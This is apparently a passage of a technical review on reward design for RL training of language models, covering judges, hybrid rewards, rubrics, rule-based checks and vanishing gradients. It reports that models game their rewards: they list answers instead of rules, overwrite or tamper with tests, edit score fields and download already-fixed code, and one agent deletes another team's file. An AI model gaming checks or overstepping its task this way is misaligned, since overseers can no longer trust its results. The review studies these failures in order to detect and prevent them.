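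One training run without hacking is weak evidence that a judge is safe. The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 23.6% of the nearly empty answers in the direct test, yet the policy never exploited this flaw during training. Huang and colleagues think the policy was too weak to discover it, so a stronger one might find it.

Developers can retrain a judge on the inputs that fooled it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of wrong acceptances during a GRPO run from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed with the original judge collapsed after retraining. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

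### HERO: a reward model inside the rule's limits

The hybrids above still give a reward of 1 or 0, so they cannot rank two wrong attempts. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues designed HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) to add a reward model's graded scores without overriding the rule-based reward.

They first tested a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, on answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. Its scores become verdicts only after someone chooses a threshold. With a low threshold, it accepted 91.7% of correct answers but also 46.4% of wrong ones. The best rule accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and its overall accuracy of 83.7% was higher than the reward model's at any threshold tested. Tao and colleagues therefore kept the rule in charge. For each problem, HERO works as follows:

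1. The policy makes several attempts, and the rule marks each one right or wrong.
2. The reward model gives each attempt a score $s$.
3. HERO rescales the scores separately within the set marked wrong and the set marked right, so that each set has its own narrow band of rewards.
4. It gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

The rescaled reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if the rule marks the attempt wrong}\\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if the rule marks it right}\end{cases}$$

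where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the width of the bands.

Suppose the rule accepts the first of four attempts and rejects the rest, and the reward model scores them 2, 5, 3 and 1. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, their rewards are 0.95, 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The second attempt has the highest reward-model score but still earns far less reward than the accepted one. The bands cannot overlap as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1.

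If the rule rejects every attempt, the rewards still differ and the policy can learn from them, but the narrow band offers little protection. Three rejected attempts with rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 have GRPO advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, because the formula divides by the rewards' standard deviation. A band four times as wide would give the same advantages, so the reward model alone determines what the policy learns from that group. The weight in step 4 would also cancel unless HERO applies it after this division.

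Tao and colleagues compared HERO with each of its parts by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems at a time. Before this stage of training, the model averaged 48.2 on four tests whose answers are easy to verify and 47.1 on two whose answers are hard to verify.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
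| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The rule did worst when the training answers were hard to verify, and the policy then scored slightly lower on the easy tests than it had before training. HERO had the best average every time, though not the best score on every test. With OctoThinker, a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, it also beat the better of its two parts by 2.0 to 5.6 points on average.

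HERO's largest gains came on the hard-to-verify tests, where the answers were judged by a GPT model that may make some of the same errors as the reward model. The gains of 1.7 to 3.7 points on the easy-to-verify tests are more reliable evidence because a rule marked the answers. Increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters made little difference, so HERO's benefit does not seem to depend on a very large reward model.

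The combination cannot correct the rule's mistakes. A correct answer that the rule rejects ranks below every accepted attempt, however high its score from the reward model. The correct answer may still rank first in a group where the rule rejects everything, which recovers some of the lost signal. A wrong answer that the rule accepts still outranks every rejected one. When the rule accepts every attempt in a group, the reward model's errors can give a correct solution a low score and therefore a negative advantage. Huang and colleagues' hybrid can overturn a wrong rejection, but this also lets a policy earn the full reward by fooling the judge.

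### Scoring steps and progress

HERO scores whole solutions. Process reward models could instead reward the sound steps in a failed attempt, but Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that policies learn to exploit these models too. When one policy was trained against a process reward model with GRPO, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the gain came from wording. Another study found that a process reward model became less accurate as the policy changed. One team avoided hacking by using the model only when every attempt at a problem failed, so the rule set the reward whenever it could distinguish between attempts.

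A general-purpose language model can also provide graded scores without special training. A judge that picks a whole number often gives two attempts the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the probabilities behind the judge's choice instead. If $p(v_g)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score level $v_g$, and $\phi(v_g)$ is that level's numerical value, the reward is the expected score

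$$R = \sum_g p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

which they average over several criteria and repeated evaluations. Suppose the judge gives one solution a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 16, and another solution chances of 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge that picks the likelier score gives both 15, but their expected scores are 15.4 and 15.1.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, this reduced the share of tied comparisons from 26.7% to zero. But breaking ties can introduce errors. In 100 repeated comparisons of a successful and a failed attempt at one database task, the ordinary judge ranked the successful attempt higher 12 times and gave a tie 88 times. The expected score on a finer scale ranked the successful attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times. In GRPO, a wrong ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction, where a tie would have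 given no signal.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method as a reward by training Qwen3-8B on the MATH problems with GRPO. The policy made 16 attempts at each problem, each at most 512 tokens long. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the reasoning in pairs of attempts, first around a random ring so that every attempt took part. It then compared the others with the leaders from that round. The results gave each attempt a preference score, which the researchers standardised within the group and added to the usual reward:

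$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The extra term was meant to help most in early training, when all the attempts at a problem are often wrong. With the judge, the policy needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, averaged over three runs. That reduction is small, and it doesn't account for the compute used to run the judge. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from problems on which every attempt failed.

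A judge can also score an unfinished attempt to estimate progress. Kwok and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of successful and failed runs from Terminal-Bench V2. The correlation between the judge's scores and the order of the steps, which is 1 if the score rises at every step, was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. Scores therefore rose almost as steadily in failed runs, which makes them a doubtful reward for partial success. Progress scores did speed up training on a robotics task by a factor of about 1.8, but by default the researchers added them only to successful attempts, so the scores could not help while every attempt failed.

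### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Many medical and scientific questions have no single reference answer. For these, a rubric lists weighted criteria, such as mentioning a side effect or advising the patient to see a doctor, and a judge decides which ones the response meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge credits the first and last, the reward is 0.7. This gives partial credit on tasks that no rule can check, but the reward can be wrong if the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric leaves something out.

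*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measures verifier failures and rubric failures separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results but took no part in training. The researchers counted a verifier failure when the training verifier credited a criterion that all three judges rejected on the same response. To find rubric failures, they asked the judges to compare responses with the rubric and then without it.

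Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical result with the weak verifier was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the small size of the main policy does not explain the rise.

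HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, showed the same contrast. The policy trained with the weak verifier reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept most or all of its gain.

The verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In about 36% of the mistakes, the verifier gave full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, it credited something the response implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific point.

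The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members agreed with human experts about as well as the strong verifier did, so some of the strong verifier's apparent mistakes may be the panel's mistakes instead. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes this less likely, but judges can make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much independent information as two.

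A stronger verifier did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

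The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to checking facts or avoiding faults, so adding material was an easy way to raise the reward. During training, responses became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, since they did not train a policy with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once.

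The strong verifier did limit the damage. Without the rubric, the panel's rating of overall medical quality fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong verifier and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, the rating fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without outside judges, when training stops helping. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the measure to stop training early, though it does not fix the rubric.

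Other researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a similar experiment, in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases after between 68 and 478 training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each step so that the policy can't optimise against a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, because changes to the training procedure don't fix them.

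## Whether models exploit rule-based checks too

Policies exploit rule-based checks as well as learned ones, although a strict rule leaves fewer openings. The claim that rules avoid reward hacking can be true of one flaw and false of another, so it helps to separate three:

- The check accepts a wrong answer.
- The check accepts a right answer that the policy reached by a shortcut, such as looking up the solution.
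- The reward includes a side payment, for instance for correct formatting, that the policy can earn without solving the problem.

Requiring an exact match with a unique answer only prevents wrong answers from being accepted as correct. The 4 by 4 Sudoku from earlier has one solution, so any grid that matches the reference solution is correct, provided the reference is. But the policy might have guessed the grid or copied it from a file, and a separate bonus for using the right tags would go to wrong grids too.

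*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out the problem of wrong answers formally. Let $R=1$ when the check accepts an answer and $c=1$ when the answer is correct. The chance of acceptance has two parts:

$$P(R=1) = P(R=1,\,c=1) + P(R=1,\,c=0)$$

Training raises the total share of answers that the check accepts, whether they are correct or wrong. A policy that gives correct answers 30% of the time and wrong answers that the check accepts 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.4, and so does one with these shares reversed. GRPO gives both kinds of answer the same advantage, so nothing in the reward stops accepted errors from displacing correct answers if the errors are easier to produce. If the check requires an exact match against a unique correct answer, it accepts no errors.

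The formula doesn't account for shortcuts to right answers, because a copied solution is still correct. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task using information it was not supposed to have.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that a policy can learn to exploit a rule-based check. It uses SLR-Bench, a set of puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logic program that captures the pattern, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

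Many programs can express the same rule, so the usual check runs the program on the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a reference answer. It accepts any program that picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. A program that merely lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, but it is a wrong answer because the task was to find a rule, and a list can't classify a new train.

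To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues checked each answer again after renaming all the trains and cars but keeping colours, lengths and other attributes the same.

| Answer | Original puzzle | Puzzle with new names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail |

They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, with one attempt per puzzle. The table shows some of the results. "Hard" refers to the top five levels, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the answer passes with the new names.

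| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
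| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | Presumably not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the puzzles. Helff and colleagues think models fall back on listing when they can't find the rule, since a list earns the full reward and a failed rule earns nothing. Some answers were plain lists, such as one in which GPT-5 mini named ten trains. GPT-5 wrote a list that looked like a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several cars, each identified by name. Helff and colleagues suspect that training favours this kind of concealment, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for a rule.

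Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their comparison between models only weakly supports this. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, had the same set-up as OLMo-3 32B but longer RLVR training, and it produced only 13.

Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

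The ordinary check therefore caused the shortcuts in this setting, and a small change to it removed them. The evidence comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A program that fully described every car of each eastbound train without using names would pass both checks and could be just as useless for new trains.

### Software tests as rewards

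A set of software tests is also a rule, and usually a loose one. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code. Unlike a model writing a Sudoku grid, a coding agent can also edit files and run commands. Helff and colleagues list cases from earlier studies in which models overwrote tests, deleted the conditions being tested, altered scoring functions or ended a program early to get a pass.

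*How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an IBM Research experiment in which models had to submit code inside a structured file that also contained a score field. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned to change the score directly, though nobody had told them to cheat. In the test environment *Countdown-Code*, a model can solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the program that tests its solution. Such tampering is easy to measure because the researchers record separately whether the tests pass and whether the arithmetic is correct.

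Developers have seen models exploit rule-based checks in their own training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's model, describes how some agents that were supposed to fix faults in software projects instead downloaded later versions in which the maintainers had already fixed them. The tests passed and the code worked, so stricter tests would not have helped. The developers prepared the environments to prevent leaks and, before reinforcement learning began, added training examples built from cases of cheating.

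Learning to exploit tests can also affect a model's behaviour outside coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model ways to bypass tests, then trained it with a reward for passing them. The model learned to use the tricks and also began to misbehave in other situations. OpenAI found that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. Such reasoning makes a flaw in the grader easier to find, though it is not itself cheating.

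Weak tests don't always have such effects. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programs that look like genuine solutions but pass because the tests miss a bug. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, for which a related project supplies about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding five runs with the original tests and five with the extra ones, and kept everything else the same. Zhang registered the main predictions in advance.

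The original tests rewarded 2,821 answers that failed the extra tests. On inspection, about 48% of these contained real bugs, while others had failed because of quirks in the tests. These mistakes inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Yet the two groups of runs ended up almost equally capable. When the extra tests were used to score tasks neither group had trained on, the runs with better tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

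The share of wrongly accepted answers was also close to its long-run level from the first training steps, and it didn't grow when Zhang trained the model for twice as long. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to look for gaps in the tests. Two other small models gave similar results on most of the main measures.

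Exploitation grew sharply halfway through training on the train puzzles, probably because that trick carries over better from one task to the next. Listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle, so each success makes the next one more likely. A bug that the checks miss in one Python exercise earns nothing on another exercise whose checks have different gaps. Zhang's models were small and the tasks short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

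### Cheating by current agents

Late-2026 models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher rates on the test for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The margins of error are wide, so small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

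These figures do not show which training reward, if any, caused the cheating. The test covers finished products whose developers used many kinds of reward. It also counts misbehavior other than fooling a score, such as when an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file another team was using.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on its circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. No training took place between these conditions, so a cheating rate measured in one setting is weak evidence about the reward used to train the model.

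### A format reward on ARC grids

A developer may add a side reward so that a program can find the answer in the response, or so that a weak policy earns something while it learns. *Running ARC through a O1/R1 style RL fine-tuning loop with GRPO* (2025), a blog post by the programmer lewish, shows how even a small side reward can go wrong. The tasks were ARC puzzles, the grid transformations described earlier. A correct grid earned 1. A wrong answer earned 0.1 if it was inside the answer tags and consisted of single digits separated by spaces, with each row on its own line.

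A single digit meets that condition. On REARC, a dataset of new examples for 400 existing ARC tasks, Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 1% of its answers right. During training, most of its responses soon became something like an ellipsis followed by the answer 3, and they averaged 10 tokens. The reward never rose above 0.1, and accuracy had barely improved when lewish stopped the run after about an hour.

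As with HERO's narrow band for rejected answers, the small size of the bonus gave no protection, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are wrong, but four have a valid format. The rewards are 0.1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.05. The valid attempts get an advantage of 1 and the others −1, exactly as if the bonus had been 1. If instead one attempt were correct and earned 1, three earned 0.1 and four earned 0, the advantages would be about 2.62, −0.20 and −0.51, and the update would discourage wrong answers in a valid format.

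With a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. In the other groups, the policy learns only from the format bonus. Once every attempt in such a group is a single valid digit, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal.

An earlier run partly supports this account. On BARC, a dataset of puzzles generated by a language model, the same policy started with a 3% success rate, so about 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one correct answer. It avoided the single-number collapse and reached 27.9% on held-out puzzles. But many BARC puzzles were trivial, and the policy's reasoning shrank to stock phrases about replacing one number with another. A different model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, did collapse to single numbers on BARC and reached only 11.8% after 100 steps, so the starting success rate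 can't be the whole explanation.

Lewish then changed the reward so that the 0.1 went only to answers with the same grid dimensions as the solution, while a merely valid format earned 0.01. The policy stopped answering with single numbers and produced proper grids, though it often just copied the test input. Its reasoning did not recover, and after about 20 steps the space for reasoning was empty in every response.

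With the same reward but PPO instead of GRPO, responses stayed longer, though they still fell from about 600 tokens to 400, and one sample showed some backtracking. The score still seemed to reach a ceiling, and the post gives no accuracy figure showing that the new reward helped the policy solve more puzzles. Each set-up ran only once, for a few hours at most, so the difference between PPO and GRPO may be due to chance. The single-number answers are more convincing, since they are exactly what the reward encouraged.

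In a small experiment with GSM8K word problems, a format reward lowered accuracy when used alone but not when combined with a larger reward for accuracy. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems under several rewards. When only format was rewarded, the share of responses with the correct tags rose from 44% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. When accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format 30%, tag use rose from 39% to 84% and accuracy from 26% to 33%. Unlike the policy on REARC, this model could already solve about a quarter of the problems, so many groups contained correct attempts it could learn from.

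### When the reward is also the measure of progress

In many training programs, the same code extracts the answer, sets the reward and reports the accuracy, so its mistakes affect both the policy's training and the reported accuracy. The GSM8K experiment measured how large these mistakes can be by running three extraction methods on the same 500 responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answer each response actually gave. The experimenter checked 50 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 48.

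| Extraction method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the correct number appears anywhere | 70% | 96% |
| Take the last number in the response | 96% | 91% |
| Take only the number inside the answer tags | 96% | 31% |

The method that reads only the tags rejected most correct answers, because the untrained policy often left the tags out. When that method was used both to reward the policy and to measure its accuracy, reported accuracy rose from 10% to 27% in 100 steps, while tag use rose from 42% to 89%. Accuracy among the tagged responses, which is reported accuracy divided by tag use, rose only from about 24% to 30%. If it had stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have lifted reported accuracy to about 21%, so roughly two thirds of the apparent gain came from better formatting.

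The ranking of the rewards also depended on the measure. The table gives results for the untrained policy and three policies, each trained with one extraction method as its reward. The policies always chose the most likely next token for the judge's column and sampled tokens, as in training, for the last column.

| Reward | Accuracy according to the judge | Accuracy by last number |
|---|---|---|
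| None (untrained) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Number anywhere | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Number in tags | 48% | 28.2% |

The table shows that the same run can look like a success or a failure depending on the measure. All three rewards helped when judged by the last number, but by the judge's figures none clearly helped and one may have done harm. The test had only 50 questions and each policy was trained once, which is too little to establish which reward is best. The results are also weak evidence for the surprising finding that the most accurate extraction method made the worst reward.

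A separate measure avoids much of this problem. Zhang scored both sets of runs with the extra tests, so the 8.37 points of inflated reward could not be mistaken for better programming. Helff and colleagues could see the exploitation begin at step 250 only because they tracked a second score that the policy was not trained on.

### Rules and learned models compared

Rules and learned reward models share most kinds of flaws, but they differ in how easily a developer can find and fix those flaws.

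| | Rule-based check | Learned reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | None for an exact match with a unique, correct reference; often some where the tests are few or many answers can pass | Usually some, and they may become more common as the policy changes |
| Shortcuts to right answers | Invisible to a rule that reads only the final answer | Sometimes visible to a judge that reads the reasoning or the agent's actions |
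| Side rewards | Formatting or grid size, if the reward pays for them separately | Length, tone or confident phrasing, even if nobody meant to reward them |
| Detection | Possible before training, by running the check on known wrong answers | Needs better judges or people, and repeated checks during training |
| Repair | Change the program or add tests | Retrain the model, which may leave or create other errors |

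Rules are easier to audit because they make the same mistake every time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing a checker with many altered answers before training starts, to catch defects such as accepting printed output as proof that a program works. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong answers (rank correlation 0.80). Once training begins, the same consistency also helps the policy exploit a rule, since a trick that works once will keep working.

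An early audit of a learned judge is less reliable because the judge's errors can become more common during training. This happened with the weak judge in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Repairing a rule also takes care. Zhang cites Rajan's audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Writing the missing tests by hand would be slow, so developers may ask a language model to write them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of such tests rejected the correct solution. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives, and a policy that solved the task would have earned no reward. A developer can catch these faulty tests by running each one on the known solution and on the wrong answer it is supposed to block. There is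 no equally simple way to check a retrained judge, because retraining may have changed its verdict on any answer.

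## When a right-or-wrong reward teaches a small model nothing

A policy that has solved the task can still go unrewarded if the test is faulty. Even with a perfect test, a policy that never solves the task gets no reward, and GRPO then has nothing to learn from. This happens more often with small models because they tend to start with lower success rates, but it also happens with large models on hard enough tasks.

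### How often a group gives no signal

Suppose a policy solves a puzzle with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. In a group of $G$ attempts, all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. Either way, every advantage is zero. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures, and so gives a learning signal, is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

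The table applies this to groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

| Success rate | All 16 attempts fail | Mixed group | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | 99.997% | 2 |
| 10% | 19% | 81% | 10 |
| 3% | 61% | 39% | 33 |
| 1% | 85% | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 10,000 |

Larger groups help, but they take proportionally more compute. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group needs about 2,300 attempts to have a 90% chance of containing at least one success.

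Using an average success rate can overestimate the share of mixed groups. If a policy solves half its puzzles 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 5%, and the formula gives 56% mixed groups. The true share is about 41%, all from the easier half.

The formula also treats $p$ as fixed and each puzzle as separate, but learning to solve one puzzle can raise the success rate on another. A policy can start to solve puzzles that never earned it a reward if similar, easier puzzles did.

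### Why whole grids are hard to get right

If each of $n$ cells in a grid is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole grid passes exact match with probability $q^n$.

| Grid | Chance that each cell is right | Chance that the whole grid is right | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 Sudoku with 8 blanks | 60% | 1.7% | 76% |
| 10 by 10 grid | 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
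| 30 by 30 grid | 99% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

To solve the largest grid half the time, a policy would need to get each cell right 99.92% of the time.

Real cells are not independent, so the success rate can be higher or lower than independence would predict. A policy that infers the rule behind an ARC puzzle may get all 900 cells right at once. If it does this 60% of the time and gets every cell wrong otherwise, its cell accuracy and success rate are both 60%. But many ARC tasks change only a few cells, so a policy that copies the input can get 95% of cells right and never solve the task.

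The chance of a complete solution also depends on how difficulty is distributed. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly filling each of four blanks in a Sudoku and a 30% chance for each of the other four. The average is still 60%, but the chance of a complete solution falls from 1.7% to 0.5%. If instead every blank has a 90% chance in half the puzzles and a 30% chance in the other half, the average success rate rises to 22%, nearly all of it from the easy puzzles.

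*ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, found that language models' accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles became more complex. Larger models and more training data helped, but not enough to offset the drop, and taking more samples per puzzle helped only modestly.

### Three ways a run can fail

People use "failure to converge" for several different problems:

- There is no signal, because every attempt at every puzzle fails. In the experiment with spurious rewards, a reward that was always zero changed nothing.
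- The signal is too rare to use. With R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, a policy with a success rate of 0.01% would succeed about once every 20 steps, or some 530 times in the whole run. A smaller run might never see a success.
- The policy collapses onto a poor habit. The rewards do vary, but they strengthen behaviour that doesn't solve the task, as when the policy on ARC grids learned to answer with a single digit.

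A developer can tell these apart by logging the share of mixed groups and reading some of the answers. If no group ever has mixed rewards, training for longer is pointless. If a few do, more attempts or more steps may be enough, although updates from other puzzles may undo the effect of one success before the next arrives. In a collapse, the reward may even rise while the answers become more alike.

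### Why the gradient shrinks

The calculation so far concerns luck in sampling. A separate problem would remain even if an algorithm could compute the average over every possible answer. For a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward on a puzzle is just $p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta p = p \;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

The expectation is the average direction that makes correct answers more likely. The formula multiplies it by the success rate, so at $p=0.01\%$ only one ten-thousandth of it remains. GRPO offsets a little of this by dividing by the standard deviation. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.87, so when successes are rare, the factor rises from $p$ to roughly $3.87p$, which is still proportional to $p$.

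Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general limit that holds for any bounded reward:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\operatorname{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the output length, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The last factor is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's possible answers. If the likely answers all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, even when a much better answer exists. The result also applies to partial credit and learned reward models, which avoid the problem only if they give different scores to the policy's likely answers.

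To separate this effect from bad luck in sampling, Razin, Zhou and colleagues built small classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. They then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was one the network now gave little probability. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels succeeded quickly. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\operatorname{std}(r)^2$, while supervised training needs at most the order of $\ln(1/\operatorname{std}(r))$. Halving the reward's standard deviation multiplies the first bound by four but adds only a constant to the second.

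They also tested the language models GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had rewards that were low and barely varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or rewarding variety did not help, but supervised training beforehand raised the result to 0.537. These models are small and old, and the tasks did not involve long reasoning, so the experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in current models.

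A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power $-1/3$. When a right-or-wrong reward has rare successes, its variance is close to the success rate $p$, so cutting $p$ by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound about tenfold, other things equal. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and the objective includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

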